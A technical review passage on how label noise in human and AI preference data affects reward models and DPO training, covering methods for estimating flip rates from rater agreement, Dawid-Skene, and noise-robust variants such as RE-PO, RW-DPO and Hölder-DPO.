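Wu also tested how a reward model's errors affect the responses it selects. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu used the corrupted reward models to select from up to 64 of these responses, and judged the quality of the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels.

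Selection with the uncorrupted reward model raised this quality score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% swaps the picks were effectively no better than random ones. Yet the scores that every corrupted model assigned to its own picks rose as N grew.

Choosing the response with the highest reward model score tends to give a high score even if the scores are pure noise. If 64 scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. True quality rises with the score only to the extent that the two are correlated, so a rising score is weak evidence that the responses are improving. Harder optimisation can weaken this evidence further by favouring responses that the reward model overrates, as a later section explains.

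Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on imperfect labels, so any errors that model shares with the corrupted models don't show up. Wu also did not train a language model against the corrupted scores.

### Why studies report such different losses

Earlier experiments with trained language models seemed to show much greater sensitivity to noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 10 percentage points more noise could lower the win rate by 30 points. The win rate was the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beat the starting model's. They used DPO to train a T5 model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to write summaries and dialogue responses. They used a larger reward model to define which response was truly better, so they could control the noise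 exactly.

The 30-point loss applies only to very noisy data. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, and the losses of 20 to 30 points occurred above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons. Both Liang and colleagues and Xu, Ye and colleagues cite the large loss without mentioning the noise rates at which it occurred, which makes moderate noise sound more harmful than it was.

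The results of a newer study seem to conflict with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2 comparisons labelled on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced different shares of the labels with random ones, trained reward models on the data, and tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The score fell from 0.843 with no labels replaced to 0.804 with 25% replaced, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%.

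A random label is often right by chance. Of the seven levels, three favour the better response, three favour the worse one and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones therefore reverses only about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. The table uses the share of labels reversed as a common scale for the results. It gives the points lost and, in brackets, their share of the loss when the labels carry no information.

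| Share of labels reversed | Wu, test accuracy (DeBERTa) | Afsharrad and colleagues, RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 0.9 (5%) | 3.9 (13%) |
| About 20% | 2.5 (14%) | 8.6 (28%) |
| About 30% | 4.5 (26%) | 12.1 (39%) |
| Labels carry no information | 17.4 (100%) | 31.1 (100%) |

On this scale the three studies mostly agree. All found limited losses at low flip rates and a collapse as the labels approached pure chance, consistent with the (1 − 2ε)² calculation. The raw numbers differ partly because the measures have different ranges. Wu's accuracy could fall by only 17.4 points, while a win rate can fall by 50, from winning every comparison to winning half.

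With 25% random labels, the RewardBench score in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments fell by 3.9 points, although they write that performance matches the clean baseline. It did match on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654). They also moved labels up or down by one level, which they call systematic noise, and the RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they moved every label. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because moves up and down were equally likely and so tend to average out. A one-level move also can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite.

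The type of noise may matter less when errors are random. Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that concentrate errors on close calls, and found no significant difference at the same noise rate. This seems to contradict Wu's result for close calls, but Wu reversed all of the selected ones, which trained the model on a consistent error, while Gao and colleagues made close calls more random.

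The effect of label noise also depends on the task. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared human labels with computer-generated ones for simulated robots that had to stand, walk or run. The two sets of labels didn't need to agree strongly to produce similarly good behaviour. Labellers can perhaps disagree in many ways about which of two clumsy walks is better and still teach a robot to walk.

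### Weak supervisors

Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to simulate a supervisor who doesn't understand the task. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small language models to supervise larger ones in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. They fine-tuned the larger model on example answers written by the small model, then had the small model compare pairs of the larger model's responses and used those comparisons for DPO. Errors in such data tend to be systematic, because the small model repeatedly fails at the same kinds of reasoning.

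After fine-tuning, the larger model did better than the small model that supervised it, though worse than it would have with correct examples. DPO then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers replaced the small model's comparisons with perfectly reliable ones on the mathematics task, DPO did improve the larger model, even though the fine-tuning examples were still flawed. So the unreliable comparisons were a main cause of DPO's failure.

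The penalty that keeps the model near its starting point couldn't solve the problem. A weak penalty worked best with reliable comparisons because it allowed large improvements. When comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the supervisor's errors, while a strong one kept it from undoing mistakes it had learned in fine-tuning. Only a narrow range of settings produced any gain. Gao and colleagues had also found that a stronger penalty generally failed to reduce the harm from noise and sometimes worsened performance.

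Ye and colleagues got better results from the same kind of comparisons by using them to improve the examples. They trained one model on each half of the examples and had each model write new answers for the other half. The supervisor compared the old and new answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the preferred ones. The examples improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This method beat DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors.

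The researchers then repeated the experiment with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write an example answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two responses. This time DPO improved the model, although the improvement soon levelled off when the penalty was weak. The results most resembled those of the earlier runs with flawed examples and reliable comparisons, so Ye and colleagues infer that people could still compare these answers fairly well within a minute. DPO's earlier failure is therefore mainly evidence about supervisors who misjudge the task, and much weaker evidence about people who are short of time.

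## Estimating noise from repeated and overlapping ratings

When two raters judge the same items, their errors cause some of their disagreements. A developer can therefore estimate an error rate from how often the raters disagree, without knowing the right answers. The estimate depends on how the raters' errors are related, which the developer can only partly infer from agreement rates.

### Two raters

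Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of responses. Each makes the wrong choice with probability e, and one rater's errors are independent of the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The 63% agreement from Anthropic's early preference data gives an error of 24.5%. (The equation has a second solution, 75.5%, so one has to assume that raters do better than chance.)

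But the two raters may not be equally good. By one account, that 63% compares the company's researchers with its annotators. If the researchers never erred, every disagreement would be an annotator's error, and the annotators' error rate would be 37%. If the researchers erred on 10% of the pairs, the annotators' rate would be about 34%. To see why agreement can't settle this, let a = 1 − 2e be a rater's accuracy on a scale where 0 means coin tossing and 1 means no errors. For two independent raters,

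2A − 1 = a₁ × a₂.

Agreement fixes only the product of the two accuracies, and many combinations have the same product.

If raters are equally good and err independently on each pair, the formula gives the lowest average error compatible with their agreement, and the true figure is higher when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose both raters are always right on 26% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so they again agree on 63% overall, but their average error is 37%.

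Raters may err on the same items because those items are hard, or because a cue such as length misleads them all. The correlation ρ between their errors measures this overlap. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the raters always err together. For equally good raters,

A = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

At 63% agreement, a correlation of 0.1 raises the implied error from 24.5% to 29%, and a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 36%.

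### Three raters

With a third rater the accuracies can be separated, provided that all three err independently. Each pair of raters supplies one equation of the form 2A − 1 = a₁ × a₂. Multiplying the two equations that contain rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's accuracy:

a₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this triplet formula to estimate the accuracy of noisy label sources, such as crowd workers and hand-written rules, without any checked labels. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This gives a₁ = 0.8, so rater 1's error rate is (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 10%. The same calculation gives error rates of 20% for rater 2 and 30% for rater 3.

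If rater 3 now copies rater 2's answer on a random tenth of the items, their agreement rises from 62% to 65.8%. Rater 3's agreement with rater 1 also rises slightly, to 66.8%, because rater 2's answers are better than rater 3's own. The formula now puts rater 1's error at about 14%, although rater 1's answers have not changed. It puts rater 2's error at 16% instead of 20%, and rater 3's at 26% instead of 29%. It therefore underestimates the error of the two related raters and overestimates that of the independent one. More items would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) analyzes, in general terms, the error that such hidden dependence causes.

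With three raters, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so no data are left to test whether the raters err independently. Adding a fourth rater makes a test possible, because there are then six rates and only four unknowns. Each rater belongs to three triplets, and if these give clearly different estimates of that rater's accuracy, some of the errors must be related. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the estimates from all triplets. In the copying example, adding a fourth rater who errs independently would give two correct estimates for rater 1 and one wrong one, so the median would be correct.

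Even this test cannot detect an error that all raters share. Suppose all raters favour confident wording, so the standard they share is wrong on 10% of the items, and each rater also makes individual mistakes in applying it. The agreement rates stay at 74, 66 and 62% and all triplets are consistent, but the true error rates are 18, 26 and 34%.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The triplet formula assumes that a rater errs equally often in both directions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did not make this assumption. They studied errors in patient records, where nobody knows the true answer, and gave each rater a separate error rate for each possible true answer. With two labels, these rates are equivalent to a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater. The algorithm usually starts from the majority vote on each item,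 then alternates between two steps.

1. **Expectation.** For each item, compute the probability of each possible true label from the votes, the raters' current error rates and the overall frequency of each label.
2. **Maximisation.** Re-estimate the error rates and label frequencies, counting each possible true label in proportion to its probability.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose rater 1 chooses response A while raters 2 and 3 choose B, their current error rates are 10, 20 and 30%, and A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96, or a probability of 49%, so the best rater's vote almost outweighs the other two combined. In the maximisation step, this item then counts as 0.51 of an error for rater 1 and 0.49 of an error each for raters 2 and 3.

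Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. It reliably finds error rates that fit the votes, but it assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. With three raters and two labels, the model has seven unknowns and the votes supply only seven independent frequencies, so again no data are left to test this assumption.

### RE-PO

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the algorithm has no overlapping votes to compare. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, use the language model in training as the missing second opinion. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, and η the annotator's reliability, which is 1 minus the flip rate. The expectation step computes the probability that the label is correct:

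w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The maximisation step trains the model towards w instead of certainty, and sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, both updates happen batch by batch.

This weakens the labels to which the model gives a low probability. With η = 0.9, a label with a probability of 0.05 has a w of 0.32, and its weight in DPO falls from 0.95 to 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, w stays above p whenever η is above one half, so training still moves the model towards even a doubtful label. This contradicts their statement that a noisy label's low w reverses the direction of training.

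Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value, if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and aren't always one half. This condition is demanding, because a developer trains on the labels to learn those preferences. They also added known amounts of random noise to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and the estimates tracked the added noise closely. Errors that depend on a feature of the responses would be a harder test than random ones.

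They then trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with four methods, including DPO, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate for all eight combinations of model and method, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for Mistral with DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5%. Label smoothing, which makes every label less certain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

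The 7-point gain also depended on starting η at 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%. The method therefore still depends on a guess at the noise rate, although the guess is now a starting value instead of a fixed one.

These runs treated all labels as coming from a single annotator. Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators, and estimated a reliability for each. Compared with plain DPO, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from telling annotators apart. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a related method that estimates annotators' reliability and gives more weight to labels with high consensus. This is sensible as long as the consensus doesn't come from a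 shared error.

### Variance components for numerical ratings

Variance is the natural measure of noise in scores. If the same rater scores the same response twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of that rater's random error. If different raters score the same response, half the average squared difference also includes variation between raters, for example because some are stricter. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a total variance of 1.5, and these two estimates are 0.4 and 0.7. Then 0.4 of the variance comes from random error, 0.3 from differences between raters, and the remaining 0.8 from differences between responses.

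This split shows that adding raters improves reliability more than repeating ratings by the same person. A single rating has a reliability of 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53, which is the share of its variance that comes from the responses. The mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7 / 3) = 0.77. The mean of three ratings by the same person reaches only 0.65, and no number of ratings by that person can raise it above 0.73, because the person's own bias remains.

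Engineers use this kind of analysis to check measuring instruments, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply it to panels of AI judges. They split each verdict into effects of the item, the judge and the conditions, such as the order of the responses. They use these effects to compute a risk score for each item, without correct labels. On five benchmarks, the majority vote of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19 to 37% of the items. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong on 6 to 24%. The score can therefore help choose which items people should check, but it misses many errors. An error that all judges make under all conditions counts as part of the item effect.

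### Cyclic triads

Inconsistency can also show up without any repeated comparison, when a judge's choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Statisticians call this a cyclic or circular triad. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula to count such triads when a judge has compared every pair among n items. If item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of cyclic triads is

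T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples, and the sum counts those without a cycle, since exactly one item in each of them beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T / T_max, where T_max is the largest possible T for that number of items, and it equals 1 when there are no cycles. For five responses with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, T is 10 − 8 = 2 and T_max is 5, so ζ is 0.6.

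The share of cyclic triads gives the flip rate under the simplest noise model, in which a true ranking exists and each comparison is reversed independently with probability ε. A triad is then cyclic with probability ε(1 − ε), so a share of 16% implies a flip rate of 20%. Coin tossing would make 25% of triads cyclic. As the number of items grows, ζ approaches (1 − 2ε)², which is also the factor by which flips reduce the information in a label.

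The judge doesn't have to compare every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that if the compared pairs are chosen at random, the triples in which all three pairs were compared give an unbiased estimate. With 100 items and 30% of the pairs compared, there are about 4,400 such triples. But a typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so a developer would have to generate a third to form a triple.

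A judge who always prefers the longer response produces no cycles, so a perfect ζ doesn't rule out systematic error. It also doesn't guarantee stable results, because a judge could use a new random ranking on every run and still be consistent within each one. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well rankings from separate runs agreed. They had three language models rank people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs. Some cycles may also be real preferences rather than noise.

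### Checking individual annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a company to check which of its paid annotators take care. It assumes that an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. This η differs from the reliability in RE-PO. A random choice is right half the time, so an η of 80% means a flip rate of 10%.

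In the first, an expert labels the same pairs as the annotator. The chance that they agree on a pair is (1 + cη) / 2, where c measures how clear the preferences are and how well the expert's preferences match the annotator's. If 75% of people prefer the same response in every pair and the expert is typical of them, c is 0.25. The expert then agrees with a fully careful annotator (η = 1) on 62.5% of the pairs, and with an annotator who is careful 80% of the time (η = 0.8) on 60%. The expert would need to check many labels to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues calculate that even a test based on the population's exact preferences needs about 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four public datasets. Far fewer are enough on the fourth, where most preferences are clear.

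In the second check, annotators rate some pairs twice. Even careful annotators sometimes change their minds, which Liu and colleagues model as a random guess with probability δ. An annotator then gives the same answer both times with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.1, the fully careful annotator repeats 95% of the answers and the other annotator 86%, a much larger difference than in the first check. The result also no longer depends on whether the annotator shares the expert's tastes.

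The weak point is δ, which Liu and colleagues expect to be small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. That rate is equally consistent with annotators who are always careful but have a δ of 0.64 and with annotators whose views are stable but who are careful only 36% of the time. Repeated ratings can still be used to rank annotators who do similar work, as long as δ is about the same for all of them. They don't reveal an annotator who always picks the longer response, and they reveal one who always picks the first only if the two responses are swapped the second time.

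### Users who label their own chats

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses and choose one. They know what they wanted, but the company can't easily ask them again or have an expert check every private question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two responses with models of different strength. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's response more often, while a careless user picks each about half the time. If μ is the share of comparisons that a fully attentive user would award to the stronger model, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

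1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, Cai and Li's method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness is distributed among users. The choices alone can't determine both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. With 40 of these, μ would be uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction, which makes η uncertain too. But the ranking of users by attentiveness doesn't depend on μ, so a developer can still drop the least attentive fifth.

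Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each, with a reward model making the attentive choices. Keeping the top 80% of users raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting point by 1 to 6 points in four settings. When both responses came from the same model, filtering had no effect on the win rate.

The main risk of the method is that, like the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested, it could discard real opinions. Here, those would be the opinions of users who prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter or simpler. The simulation doesn't test this risk, because all its attentive users share the same taste.

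### What repeated labels buy

If raters err independently at a rate of 24.5%, which produces 63% agreement, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 15%, and the majority of five is wrong about 10% of the time. If the same 63% agreement comes from a mixture of clear pairs and coin tosses, the majority is wrong 37% of the time however many people vote.

AI judges can fall far short of the independent case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli summarises the overlap in the judges' errors with the effective number of votes,

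n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would give about as much as 2.6. If the judges had erred independently at each level of difficulty, their majority would have been right on about 94% of the items. It was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The Dawid-Skene algorithm and accuracy-weighted votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall across the datasets. Human raters were equivalent to more independent judges, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, although the standard for correct answers also came from people.

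Better judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56 on one benchmark, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Each was right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote 93.3%. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%, so a higher n_eff doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Both Kohli and Hossain et al. could compute these correlations only because they had reference answers.

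Even with independent raters, new items are often a better use of money than repeats. A label with a flip rate ε of 24.5% carries 0.26 times as much information as a clean one, by the rough measure (1 − 2ε)². A majority vote of three raises this to 0.49, but single labels on three different pairs carry 0.78 in total. New items also give a more precise estimate of a model's average score in a test. With the variances from the five-point example and a different rater for each rating, the average has a variance of 0.005 if 300 responses are rated once each, and 0.010 if 100 responses are rated three times each. Repeats make more sense when prompts are scarce, or when each label matters individually, as in a test set that developers will reuse for years.

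A developer also needs some repeated labels to estimate the noise, but a small share of the dataset is enough. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a second label on 500 adds only 5% to the number of labels. If two raters agree on 63% of those 500 pairs, the implied error rate is 24.5%, plus or minus about four percentage points. With 100 pairs, the margin is about nine points. These margins cover only sampling error. If the two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the true error rate would be 29%, and labeling more pairs would not reveal the correlation.

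## Estimating noise when each item has one label

A developer who can't collect repeated labels can still compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on the other labels. Suppose the model gives response A a 98% chance of being preferred, but the label favours B. The label may be flipped, but it may also record an unusual preference, or the model may be wrong. To estimate the flip rate, the developer has to work out how many of the disagreements between model and label are due to flips.

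### Flips and weak preferences

Flips move the recorded shares towards one half, and so do weak preferences. Let s be the scale of the preferences, so that a margin d gives A a probability of σ(sd) before any flips. For small margins, the probability that the record favours A is then approximately

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)sd / 4.

The flip rate ε and the scale s appear only as the product (1 − 2ε)s, so we can't use close calls to tell frequent flips from weak preferences. The table compares a flip rate of 20% at scale 1 with no flips at scale 0.6, which give the same product. The last column shows roughly how many labels it takes for the two shares to differ by two standard errors.

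| Margin | Share for A (ε = 0.2, s = 1) | Share for A (ε = 0, s = 0.6) | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.574 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.789 | 0.917 | 40 |

Only clear comparisons separate the two explanations, and even these numbers are a best case in which the developer knows the margins. In practice, the developer has to fit the margins to the same labels. If each prompt has only two responses and the reward model can fit any margin, every recorded share corresponds to some margin with no flips, so the data set only an upper limit on the flip rate ε. For example, if flips are uniform and 97% of the held-out labels in some group of pairs agree with the model, ε is at most about 3%. This limit doesn't apply to harder pairs if raters make more errors on them.

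A third response to the same prompt adds information, because Bradley-Terry margins have to add up. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 2, B beats C by 2, and the flip rate ε is 0.2. The recorded shares are then 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C, and 0.79 for A over C. Without flips, the first two shares would imply 0.88 for A over C, so the recorded 0.79 suggests flips. But this inference depends on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The same three shares would arise if nobody made an error and 20% of raters had exactly the opposite preferences.

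As with two raters, a developer also has to assume that labels are right more often than wrong, because reversing every score and replacing ε with 1 − ε would fit the data equally well.

Some researchers don't need to separate flips from weak preferences because they aren't estimating the flip rate. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a user's choices between outputs to infer the relative weights the user gives to several qualities. Their Bradley-Terry model divides the margin by a temperature, and a high temperature can mean either a careless user or one with weak preferences. They require the weights to sum to one, because otherwise doubling both the weights and the temperature would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

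### What one label can reveal

Suppose a developer knew all the true margins. Luo and colleagues prove that even then, the best possible test of whether a particular label is flipped errs with probability

1 / (1 + exp|d|),

if flips are as likely as not beforehand. That is 50% for a tie, 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 4.7% at 3. The formula also gives the share of raters who really prefer the lower-scored response. A flipped label looks exactly like one of theirs, so more data on other pairs can't improve the test.

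At realistic flip rates, a label that contradicts the margin is weaker evidence of a flip. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a margin of 2 is still more likely to be genuine than flipped. A flip becomes more likely only when the margin is above about 2.2.

Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Across n labels with the same large margin, the best test makes about n × exp(−|d|) mistakes, so margins somewhat above log n are enough to find all the flips, as Luo and colleagues prove. For 10,000 labels, log n is 9.2, and at that margin only one person in 10,000 would prefer the other response. They also prove that if a fixed share of the pairs have limited margins, no method can identify all the flips in a large dataset. This proof again assumes that each label has a 50% chance of being flipped.

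A developer can estimate the flip rate without finding the flips. Among 10,000 labels on pairs with a margin of 3, about 470 would contradict the margin if there were no flips, and about 1,380 would if the flip rate were 10%. The developer can calculate the rate from the excess, although nobody could tell which 950 or so of the 1,380 are flips. But the result depends heavily on the margin. If the true margin were 2, the same 1,380 contradictions would imply a flip rate of only 2.5%.

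### RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues' own method, Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), looks for individual flips during training. If w is the reliability of a label, the probability of the recorded label is

1/2 + (w − 1/2)m,

where m runs from −1, when the model confidently contradicts the label, to 1, when it confidently agrees. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at w = 0 the model learns from the reversed label. If every w could move freely, the method could blame every contradiction on the label. It therefore adds a penalty that grows as w falls below 1 and levels off once w is very small. Training has four steps.

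1. Fit the model with ordinary DPO, with every w at 1.
2. Measure how strongly the model's margin supports or contradicts each label, in standard deviations of the margins.
3. Lower w for labels that the model contradicts by more than a chosen cut-off, and leave w at 1 for the rest.
4. Continue training with the new weights and return to step 2.

Luo and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.85 standard deviations for language models. With this cut-off, a label that conflicts with the model's prediction by two standard deviations gets a w of about 0.66 in the first round. In the language-model runs, w stayed above one half, so the method only weakened suspicious labels. With other settings, w can reach zero, which reverses the label.

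Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the direction of the preferences and correct the detectable flips, even if the share of flipped labels stays constant as the dataset grows. Earlier guarantees required that share to shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, that every label is either fully reliable or certain to be reversed, and that margins grow faster than log n. The first DPO fit must also point in roughly the right direction, and even a minority of flips can prevent this if they are tied to some feature. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover their language-model settings.

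In simulations with random flips, the relative error of the estimated preferences was 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for DPO. An older form of logistic regression that allows for a single overall flip rate nearly matched RW-DPO, at 0.385. When flips occurred only on clear comparisons, RW-DPO found 95% of them, and 91% of the labels it flagged were real flips. A simpler regression that discards suspicious labels found 94% of the flips, and 95% of the labels it flagged were real. Luo and colleagues also tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer who doesn't know the noise level doesn't have.

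They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. The table gives win rates in percent against a model they trained with ordinary DPO and no added flips. PLC-DPO, another recent method, trains on a blend of each label and its reversal.

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
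| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO withstood the added flips well, but probably not mainly because it found them. It flagged only 30 to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels and did just as well. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may mainly keep the model from fitting its training labels too closely, or correct errors that UltraFeedback already contained.

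The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the flip rate. According to the published detection rates, when the true rate rose from 10% to 30%, the flagged share rose only from about 13% to 18%. The flags also depend on how far training has progressed. Depending on the flip rate, 17–42% of the flagged labels were real flips after one pass through the data, and 24–50% were after two.

### Hölder-DPO

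Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate the flip rate directly. Their method, Hölder-DPO, reduces the influence of implausible labels on training by multiplying each label's usual DPO weight, 1 − p, by p^γ. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and γ is a setting that they normally keep at 2. For a label with p = 0.05, the weight drops from 0.95 to about 0.002.

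With γ = 2, a label has the most influence at p = 2/3, and its influence falls towards zero as the label becomes more implausible. Statisticians call this the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four of its variants lack it, including the version by Chowdhury and colleagues that corrects for a known flip rate. A drawback of the property is that correct labels also have little influence when the model gives them a very low probability, so labels that could correct an error learned early in training have little effect.

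To estimate ε, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that flipped pairs have very low probability under the true model, so that p^γ averages close to zero over them. They call this tail contamination. Training then effectively fits only the clean data, a fraction 1 − ε of the total. They therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a scaling parameter ξ, find the ξ that fits best, and estimate ε as 1 − ξ.

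No separate search for ξ is necessary, because it follows from the probabilities of the fitted model. With averages over all recorded labels, the published formula simplifies to

ξ = mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every clean label p = 1 and every flipped label p = 0, each of the three means is 1 − ε, and so is ξ. The paper gives the final estimate as min{0, 1 − ξ}. This should presumably be max, because ξ can't exceed 1 in this formula, so min would always return zero.

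The estimate is too low when the model gives flipped labels only moderately low probabilities, as it does on close calls. Genuine disagreement can make the estimate too high. Suppose no label is flipped, people split 80 to 20 on every pair, and the model has learned that split exactly. Then p is 0.8 for four fifths of the labels and 0.2 for the rest. With γ = 2, the formula gives an ε of 14%, although the true value is zero.

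In the first experiment, GPT2-large, an early language model, wrote continuations of film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive. Fujisawa and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal scores to avoid most close calls, and flipped 10 to 40% of the remaining 10,000 training labels. With γ = 2, the estimates were accurate up to a true flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, they depended strongly on γ. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged labels that were real flips.

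| γ | Estimated flip rate | Real flips among flagged labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0% | 64% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 93% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 79% |

A higher γ makes the tail assumption easier to satisfy, because even a moderate p becomes small when raised to a high power. The estimate then includes more of the flipped labels, but also more correct ones. The best γ here was 6, but a developer who didn't already know the true rate would have no reason to choose it.

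A second experiment used Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic's HH dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. The estimates were almost perfect with γ = 2, even with many added flips. This is encouraging, but the tail assumption is likely to hold on this dataset because comparisons between a GPT-4 answer and a rejected one are usually clear.

The method also improved training. In a test on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 compared an 8-billion-parameter model's responses with the ones preferred in the dataset. It chose the model's responses in 63.1% of cases after training with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% after training with DPO. Such gains don't require an accurate estimate of ε, because the training loss already limits the influence of improbable labels.

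### How noisy is HH-RLHF?

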